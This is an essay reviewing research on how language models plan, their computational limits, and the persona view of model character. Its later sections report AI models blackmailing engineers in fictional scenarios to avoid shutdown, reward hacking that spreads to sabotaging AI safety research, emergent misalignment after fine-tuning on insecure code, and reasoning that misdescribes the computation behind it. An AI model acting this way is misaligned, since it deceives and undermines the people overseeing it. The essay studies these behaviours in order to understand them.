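In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. A single unit in such a network is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the activity of these units using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers labelled features by reading the passages in which they were active.

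For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of the others and the probability of the output. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and these effects as arrows. Then they remove the nodes that matter little and group similar ones by hand. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the arrows ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

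The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated the California features, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme when it reached the last word.

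In the attribution graph, however, features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the last word of the line. They also helped produce "like", since a comparison is an easy way to get from hunger to a rabbit.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the earlier words changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make Claude end the line with "green", which does not rhyme, by activating a feature taken from a different poem. Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

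The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Claude originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers also list as a success a line in which injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

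The 70% figure measures how well an injected plan controls the line, not how often Claude plans without interference. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, Claude may have improvised, or the second network may have had no feature for the word Claude was planning.

Much of what Claude does remains unexplained. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their discoveries capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Each graph contains error nodes, which represent activity that the second network failed to reproduce and that nobody can interpret. The method also treats Claude's attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model draws on one earlier token rather than another. The published examples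 are successes chosen from a larger number of attempts. They prove that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme a line in advance, but they give little indication of how much of its writing it plans.

### Why changing a plan is better evidence than reading one

An easier way to look for plans is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a later token from the model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about that token. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though counting in twos requires no plan.

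A model's state may also contain information that the model never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for this in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In general text, their probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, where the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did much better, especially in the largest models.

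They then intervened using activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied its internal state at the line break from the second run into the first. If the model relies on a rhyme stored at the line break, its next line should now rhyme with "fear". This worked 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B at the best layer. It almost never worked in the largest Qwen and Llama models, although the probes had found the rhyme at the line break there too. Those models relied throughout on the last word of the first line.

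If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break. Their figure for Gemma is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of lines, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. They also traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that move information between token positions. Finding a specific mechanism makes the result harder to dismiss as a side effect of disturbing the network.

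Interventions can also mislead. Inserting a strong signal for "green" may make a model write the word even if it never uses such signals when left alone. Ma and Rui say this remains possible for their patches. Suppressing the "rabbit" features is more convincing in this respect, because they were already active and Claude's line changed without them.

### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen use a strict definition of planning. The model must internally represent a later word or idea, and that representation must cause the model both to write it and to choose preceding words that fit it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

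The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many of the failures, even in middle-sized models. In a similar task about counting, some of the smaller models could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

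The same Qwen models planned very little when writing couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the end of a line of poetry became active, and the model then took the rhyme from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. In a few couplets, the researchers found features that seemed to be used to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

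*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign of planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, continued the carrot line. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", apparently by combining cues from sound and theme late in the line. "Habit" was also one of the words Claude had considered in advance, so a reader can't tell from the finished poem whether a model planned its rhyme.

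In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had from 1 billion to 32 billion weights, though it was weaker in the small ones. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between a model's internal states after lines ending in one rhyme and after lines ending in the other. Adding this difference to the model's internal state at the end of a first line steered the next line towards the second rhyme. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

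To test whether the middle of the second line made the rhyme more likely, researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as planning. In most of Maar and colleagues' models, steering had a strong effect only at the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of "wing" may have the same effect as changing the first line, in which case it isn't evidence that the model planned the second. The completion test is better evidence, but a model could pass it by looking ahead two or three words. For example, one of Maar and colleagues' steered lines ended with "sun and rain", and "rain" is easy to predict after "sun and".

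Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Using a different method, Ma and Rui also found that Gemma 3 27B was the exception among the Gemma 3 models. Planning generally increased with size within a family, but size is not sufficient. The Llama model with 70 billion weights had no usable plan at the line break, while a Gemma model less than half as large had one.

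Post-training may also affect planning. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on Maar and colleagues' measures. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning could encourage planning further. Under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so the wrong article stays in the text.

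### From a planned word to a dependable agent

Claude's planning of the rhyme "rabbit" shows that a system trained on next-token prediction can look ahead, but it is much weaker evidence about agents. Claude had to keep the planned rhyme for only about eight tokens, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions and read a tool's output after each one. None of these experiments tests whether an agent would keep an internal plan for that long, or revise it when a result showed that it was wrong. An agent could also have a plan and fail to carry it out, since the running-sum models made mistakes even when they were given every step.

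Choosing a rhyming word in advance is also simpler than working out a sequence of dependent steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a sequence models can handle without writing out the steps. It used path-star graphs, in which several arms branch from a start node, and asked models only for the first node on the path. A small transformer trained from scratch could solve graphs whose arms had three nodes beyond the start, an improvement on the total failure in earlier work. It failed at four, as Frydenlund's 2024 models had.

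Much larger models managed only a few more steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in its prompt and its reasoning turned off. Even these results came from generous scoring, which credited a model with a given length if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms.

The limit seems to come more from how the networks learn than from what they can compute. Models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. This is consistent with Frydenlund's finding that models need easier examples to build on.

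Writing the steps down made a far bigger difference. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward trace before answering, the models solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most tested, after only 20 training updates. With the trace written out, each step requires a single lookup, and its result becomes part of the input for the next step.

Unlike the "rabbit" features, a thinking model's written plan consists of tokens that stay available as long as the software keeps them in the context, and a person or another program can check it. An agent that handles a long task well probably depends more on written plans than on silent lookahead. If so, its reliability depends on whether it keeps consulting the plan, revises it when circumstances change, and would produce the same steps in the same order on another run.

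Xu and colleagues think models' weakness at silent planning helps oversight, because a model that can't work out a complicated scheme internally will have to write it down, where a monitor can read it. That inference assumes that limits measured on star graphs apply to other kinds of planning. It also assumes that the written reasoning describes what the model is doing, and Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which it did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

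The measurements support a narrow prediction about agents. When the right first step depends on a long chain of consequences, a model that has to act immediately is likely to choose badly, and it should do much better if it can work through them in writing first. For example, an agent designing a database should write out the queries it will have to handle before creating the first table.

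## The argument from fixed computation per token

Models that have to answer immediately can trace only a few steps of a star graph. A broader argument starts from a similar limit, which is that a transformer does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length, however hard the task is. According to this argument, if a task takes more arithmetic than that, the model has to get it wrong, and so does any agent built on it.

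Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, presented this as a mathematical proof. Varin Sikka, of Stanford University, wrote the paper with his father Vishal, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Few people noticed it until Wired covered it in January 2026. Futurism then published Frank Landymore's article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

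The argument is that some tasks take more operations than a transformer performs. Processing an input of N tokens takes it about N² × d operations, where d is the number of values it uses to represent each token. A model given a task that needs more than that would answer wrongly, or be right only by accident. An agent uses the same model, so it would have the same limit. A second agent couldn't check the first one's answer, because checking would also take too many operations. Unlike LeCun's argument, this one would apply even to a model that never made random errors.

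### The cost of a pass and the cost of a job

The Sikkas counted the operations in one pass of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. It performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every input of 17 tokens. A request to explain renewable energy got exactly as much computation as a question asking for a number whose square is four times its double, minus twelve. The argument is right that, in a single pass, a harder question of the same length gets no extra computation.

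For 17 tokens, though, the formula underestimates the amount of computation by a factor of more than 100,000. This model's d is 3,072, so N² × d is about 890,000 operations. Almost all the computation is multiplication by the model's 3.2 billion weights, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. The N² term dominates only for very long inputs.

A more serious problem is that a task usually takes many passes. The model runs again for every token it writes, adding more than 6 billion operations each time, so a 10,000-token answer takes over 60 trillion. Sikka and Sikka describe this procedure, but they compare the computation needed for the whole task with that of a single pass. An agent keeps making passes until it stops, and it can also start a program that does its computation outside the network.

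### Do their examples need too much computation?

The argument uses the time-hierarchy theorem to show that some tasks exceed the limit. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems that it can't solve with less. Their proof constructs a problem on which every faster program fails at least once. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions that theorems built on this kind of "diagonal" construction need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions from them. The time-hierarchy theorem doesn't establish whether planning a route through 20 cities is too hard for a particular model.

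According to the paper's theorem, a model will hallucinate whenever a prompt of length N contains a task of size n that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N. The paper's formula doesn't support this for a task of n³ steps if n is also smaller than d, because n³ is then less than N² × d. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method, one of the paper's examples, takes n³ multiplications. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² alone is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³.

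Another example is listing every string of length k made from n symbols. There are nᵏ of them, so the list soon becomes too long for anyone to write. With two symbols and a length of 20, there are 1,048,576. A model that did write the list would make at least one pass per string, so its computation would grow with the list. The Sikkas add that a model can't correctly work out how many strings there are, but that only requires calculating nᵏ, and 2²⁰ takes at most 19 multiplications.

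The paper's example of checking is the travelling salesperson problem, where an agent has to verify that a proposed round trip through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing the trip with every alternative means looking at 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Held and Karp published a faster exact method in 1962, using dynamic programming. For each set of cities, and each city where a path through that set could end, it records only the length of the shortest such path, working from smaller sets to larger ones. This takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 4 × 10⁸. The small Llama model performed 260 times as many operations to process a 17-token input.

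Llama might still be unable to check the route in one pass, because training has fixed what its operations do and most of them happen in parallel. But an agent can write a short program that uses Held and Karp's method, and an ordinary computer will run it quickly.

Sikka and Sikka also claim that checking an answer is often harder than finding it, and that in general it takes at least as much time. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether C = A × B, we can pick a column r of random zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 such tests.

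### What a transformer can't do in one pass

Better-founded limits on a single pass depend on how many operations can run one after another, rather than on the total number. For example, a transformer with 30 layers that must track a ball hidden under one of five cups has only 30 sequential stages to do it in, whether the list of swaps has ten entries or ten thousand. It can save stages by combining swaps in parallel, but if a widely believed conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

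In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages. They then examine what more a transformer can solve when it receives an input of n tokens and writes intermediate tokens before answering.

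| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | Decide whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another |
| Any power of n | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

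In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one token per step. Each token records the machine's latest move, including any symbol it wrote on its tape. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer looks up the last token that recorded a write there. A task that takes a Turing machine n³ steps therefore takes about n³ tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that writing out steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

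Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens solve the problem, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, while a single step of the task may need more computation than that. The Turing machine construction avoids this problem by breaking the task into steps small enough for one pass.

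They also argue that models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks, and this objection is much stronger. If n is 1,000, n³ is a billion tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large transformer are "likely intractable in practice". Their theorem also concerns an idealised transformer with suitable weights. Training may not find such weights, and a real model may make mistakes.

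The Sikkas concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention systems that combine a model with more rigorous methods. An agent with a code interpreter is such a system. Their argument therefore applies mainly to a model with no tools and little room to write, which few companies would deploy as an agent.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

As evidence that reasoning models still fail, they cite a study from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* tested these models on puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

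Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that its accuracy was below 80% with seven disks and practically zero with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm and they only had to carry out the steps.

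Sikka and Sikka say the Tower of Hanoi requires an exponential amount of computation, but this is only because the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. Each move is easy to work out, and eight disks take just 255 moves. A limit of 100 billion operations per forward pass therefore can't explain why a model fails to solve the puzzle with eight disks.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the experiment's design. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models also stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, which Apple's researchers later dropped. But it doesn't explain the failures with eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens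 and the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

Random sampling of tokens doesn't explain them either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% under ordinary sampling.

Another objection was clearly correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong on cases that couldn't be solved. They removed those cases, but noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

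Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers reply that tools would defeat the purpose of their test, just as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. That is reasonable for testing how well a model reasons by itself, but someone who wants an agent to finish a job has no reason to forbid the program.

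Marcus acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argues that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. He adds that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing code, but not reliably.

### What the retests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about output length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. The length of a solution was also a poor guide to its difficulty in solvable versions of River Crossing. The model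 reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

Newer models have the same kind of problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions and often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning algorithmically, so a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching.

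This inference is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even rare errors add up. A worker who follows the right algorithm with a 0.1% chance of error per move would succeed 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions, asked for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and found that the decline in accuracy fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop in the Apple study was steeper than a constant error rate would produce. At a constant rate, 80% success with seven disks (127 moves) would imply about 64% with eight (255 moves), not zero. The shorter reasoning on harder puzzles may have contributed.

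A system can also correct such errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without special training in reasoning. Their system made a separate request for every move and gave the model only the information it needed for that move. It discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the right move is

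P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a system that takes a single vote per move would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. If a move must lead by four votes to be chosen, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99%. The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. The researchers also divided the task into steps in advance, which is often the hard part of real work. Still, the system completed an exponentially long task using language models with fixed computation per token.

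For most calculations, running code takes much less computation than a million votes. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two frontier models problems that require following a long chain of logical operations. On the deep problems, their accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% with a tool for running code, even counting incomplete responses as failures.

### Letting a proof checker decide

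Code can also check an agent's work, which matters because the Sikkas consider software verification an especially important case. They point out that the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its size, so nobody can examine them all. A proof can cover every state with one general argument, just as a proof about all even numbers doesn't need to list them. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but checking it is routine because a proof-checking program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

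Suppose an agent has to prove that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. People can write such proofs, but it takes a long time. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts about 20 person-years.

The agent would write its proof one token at a time and might make many mistakes on the way. Those mistakes would waste time and money, but they wouldn't make an accepted proof wrong, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. How much we can trust the result then depends on the checker and the statement it checked, and hardly at all on how the model computes. The agent's reliability determines how often it finds a proof and how much that costs.

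People still have to check the statement itself. The proof in this example wouldn't cover inputs above the size limit, and a library can be free of memory errors and still compute the wrong thing. Most agents also do work that nobody can specify completely in formal terms. A program can check that a flight booking has the right date and is within budget, but not whether the traveller would have preferred the train.

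## Models as simulators of characters

The simulator view accepts that language models are next-token predictors but concludes that they can have judgment, which many people who use that description doubt. What people write depends on what they know and want, so a system that predicts text well has to model the people who wrote it. For example, working out that a traveller would have preferred the train takes judgment, and a model that can predict what a good travel agent would write next can also recommend the train.

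*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends but keep the same values. Because these characteristics persist, a model that infers them can better predict the rest of the speaker's text, which lowers its loss. The careful and careless authors in the running-sum example had very simple personas.

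### The simulator and its characters

The view takes its name from *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. AI safety researchers had for years compared agents that pursue goals on their own, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT models were none of these, as Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Janus compares a model to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike. The model is the simulator, and it can produce a character who pursues a goal that the model itself does not pursue.

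If Janus is right, an agent has the judgment of whichever character its context evokes, so the same model could be prudent in one setting and reckless in another. This assumes that later training has not given the model one stable character, which was a reasonable assumption just before ChatGPT came out.

Jacob Andreas made a narrower claim the same year in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that these inferences affect what it writes next. An agent's judgment should then depend on how competent the writer of its context seems, so an agent working on a badly written program might add more bad code.

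In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds stress that a conversation usually fits many characters at once. In their example, a model says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions to guess what it is. If the user gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. A person would have chosen the object at the start. An agent's stated intentions may likewise vary between runs, although Claude's rhymes show that models do decide some things in advance.

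Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A scientist reporting an experiment copies the result from a notebook, while a model predicting the same sentence has to work out how the experiment would have gone. Pretraining can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the writers. The argument allows for agents more competent than any person, but it gives no reason to expect them to have good judgment, because a system that can predict both a fool and a genius need not resemble either.

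### Selecting one character

Today's agents have had a lot of later training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the simulator view to cover it. The three Anthropic researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs a request x with an answer y, then

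P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Characters who would have given that answer become more probable. To predict what an AI assistant will do, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the Assistant character would do. This gives a reason to follow Piper's advice to expect what a smart, motivated human would do, because developers train the Assistant to be roughly that character. The context can still shift the character, so this view does not imply that the Assistant behaves consistently everywhere.

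The persona selection model also predicts that an AI's lapses of judgment will resemble those of people or fictional characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started a sentence about a secret goal in Claude Opus 4's reasoning, the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

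*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more serious case, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. A model imitating the AIs in thrillers might do this, but so might a system that had acquired its own goal and needed to keep running to achieve it. We therefore can't tell from the blackmail which explanation is right. Experiments that change what a model learns about its character are more informative.

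### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The best-known of these experiments is in *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including wishes to harm or dominate people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

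This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as teaching a security class.

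Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad advice instead of bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. The models then gave harmful answers to 17–35% of general questions, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good answers in the same fields.

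*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The study also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, it could not have learned the misalignment from the style of someone else's text.

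### Why the reason for the code matters

The teaching control used the same code with a different user request, so the code alone can't explain the difference in behaviour. General damage from fine-tuning can't explain it either, since training on secure code left the model's behaviour intact. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o with no safety training. It showed general misalignment only after training on bad advice, so a loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect.

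The control is easy to explain in terms of character. Suppose that one in a thousand candidate Assistants is malicious and the rest are helpful, and that a malicious one would hide a flaw in half its answers, while a helpful one would do so in one answer in a thousand. One answer with a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 500, raising its probability from 0.1% to about 33%. A second raises it to more than 99%. But if the user asked for a flaw, both characters would provide one, so the answer is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 0.1%.

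Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this kind of control into a training method. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code before fine-tuning a model on them. When tested without the instruction, the model gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. It still wrote insecure code, so it had learned the behaviour without the broader character. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not flaws did not help. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterward.

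Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model simulating a character. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, but only 0.7 if an instruction raises that probability to 50%, so training tends to change the model less. They used the same method on traits unrelated to morals. When they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

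So inoculation alone is weak evidence that models represent characters, because it works on any trait an instruction can describe. The character account does more to explain why training on insecure code would lead to talk of ruling the world, since a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to wish people harm. An explanation based only on how surprising the code was would leave unexplained why training on it changed the answers to those particular questions.

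### When cheating spreads

Developers don't normally train models to write insecure code, but they do train agents by reward, and some agents learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether this leads to other misconduct. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Although it had not been trained to do either, the model also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage AI safety research 12% of the time.

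In another version, a line in the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Since the amount of cheating hardly changed, the difference must have come from what the cheating implied about the model's character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

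Cheating doesn't always come with such broad misbehavior. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks but gave no harmful answers on their main test. It did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which would matter more in an agent than harmful answers would.

Good answers in conversation can also be misleading. In the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in that setting, but it still misbehaved as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies, including inoculation. Some of the resulting models gave no harmful answers in standard tests but became misaligned when the prompt contained cues that resembled the bad training data. If the cue is a coding environment, an agent could encounter it daily.

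### Directions for character traits

If training selects a character, researchers should be able to find traces of it in the network. One method is to have a model write answers with a trait and answers with the opposite trait, average its internal state over each set, and subtract:

v = average state (evil answers) − average state (harmless answers)

The result is a persona vector v, a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding a multiple of v while the model writes should make its answers more evil.

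In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues used this method to test whether such directions exist before post-training, as the persona selection model implies. They chose OLMo-3-7B because its developers had published copies saved throughout pretraining. To get the evil trait from a base model, they described a man named Alex who intended harm, then had the model continue scenarios such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet.

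Usable directions for traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions were quite different from the final ones, but they still changed the behaviour of the post-trained model. Traits developed at different rates. The evil direction reached full strength early, while the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

These results show that a direction can produce a trait, but not that a model normally uses that direction. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by starting from models that already misbehaved. They divided GPT-4o's internal activity into features, much as the Anthropic researchers did with Claude's rhymes, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. In ordinary text, one such feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Suppressing it reduced harmful answers in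 the misaligned models, and strengthening it produced harmful answers in the original GPT-4o.

This "toxic persona" feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the model still gave no harmful answers in the main test. Several of the other features that controlled misalignment related to sarcasm, so some of the fine-tuned models may be playing a character closer to a joker who gives terrible advice than to a saboteur with a plan.

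Vetter and colleagues identified similar features in their open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced harmful answers 62% of the time, more often than training on any of their bad data did. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features they had identified and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

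Fine-tuning on those web pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The persona selection model can explain the difference, because a villainous answer to a user's question is evidence that the Assistant is a villain, which a web page about a villain is not. But the pairs also differed from the web pages in wording and structure, so the experiment can't show that this explanation is correct.

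### Traits from human characters

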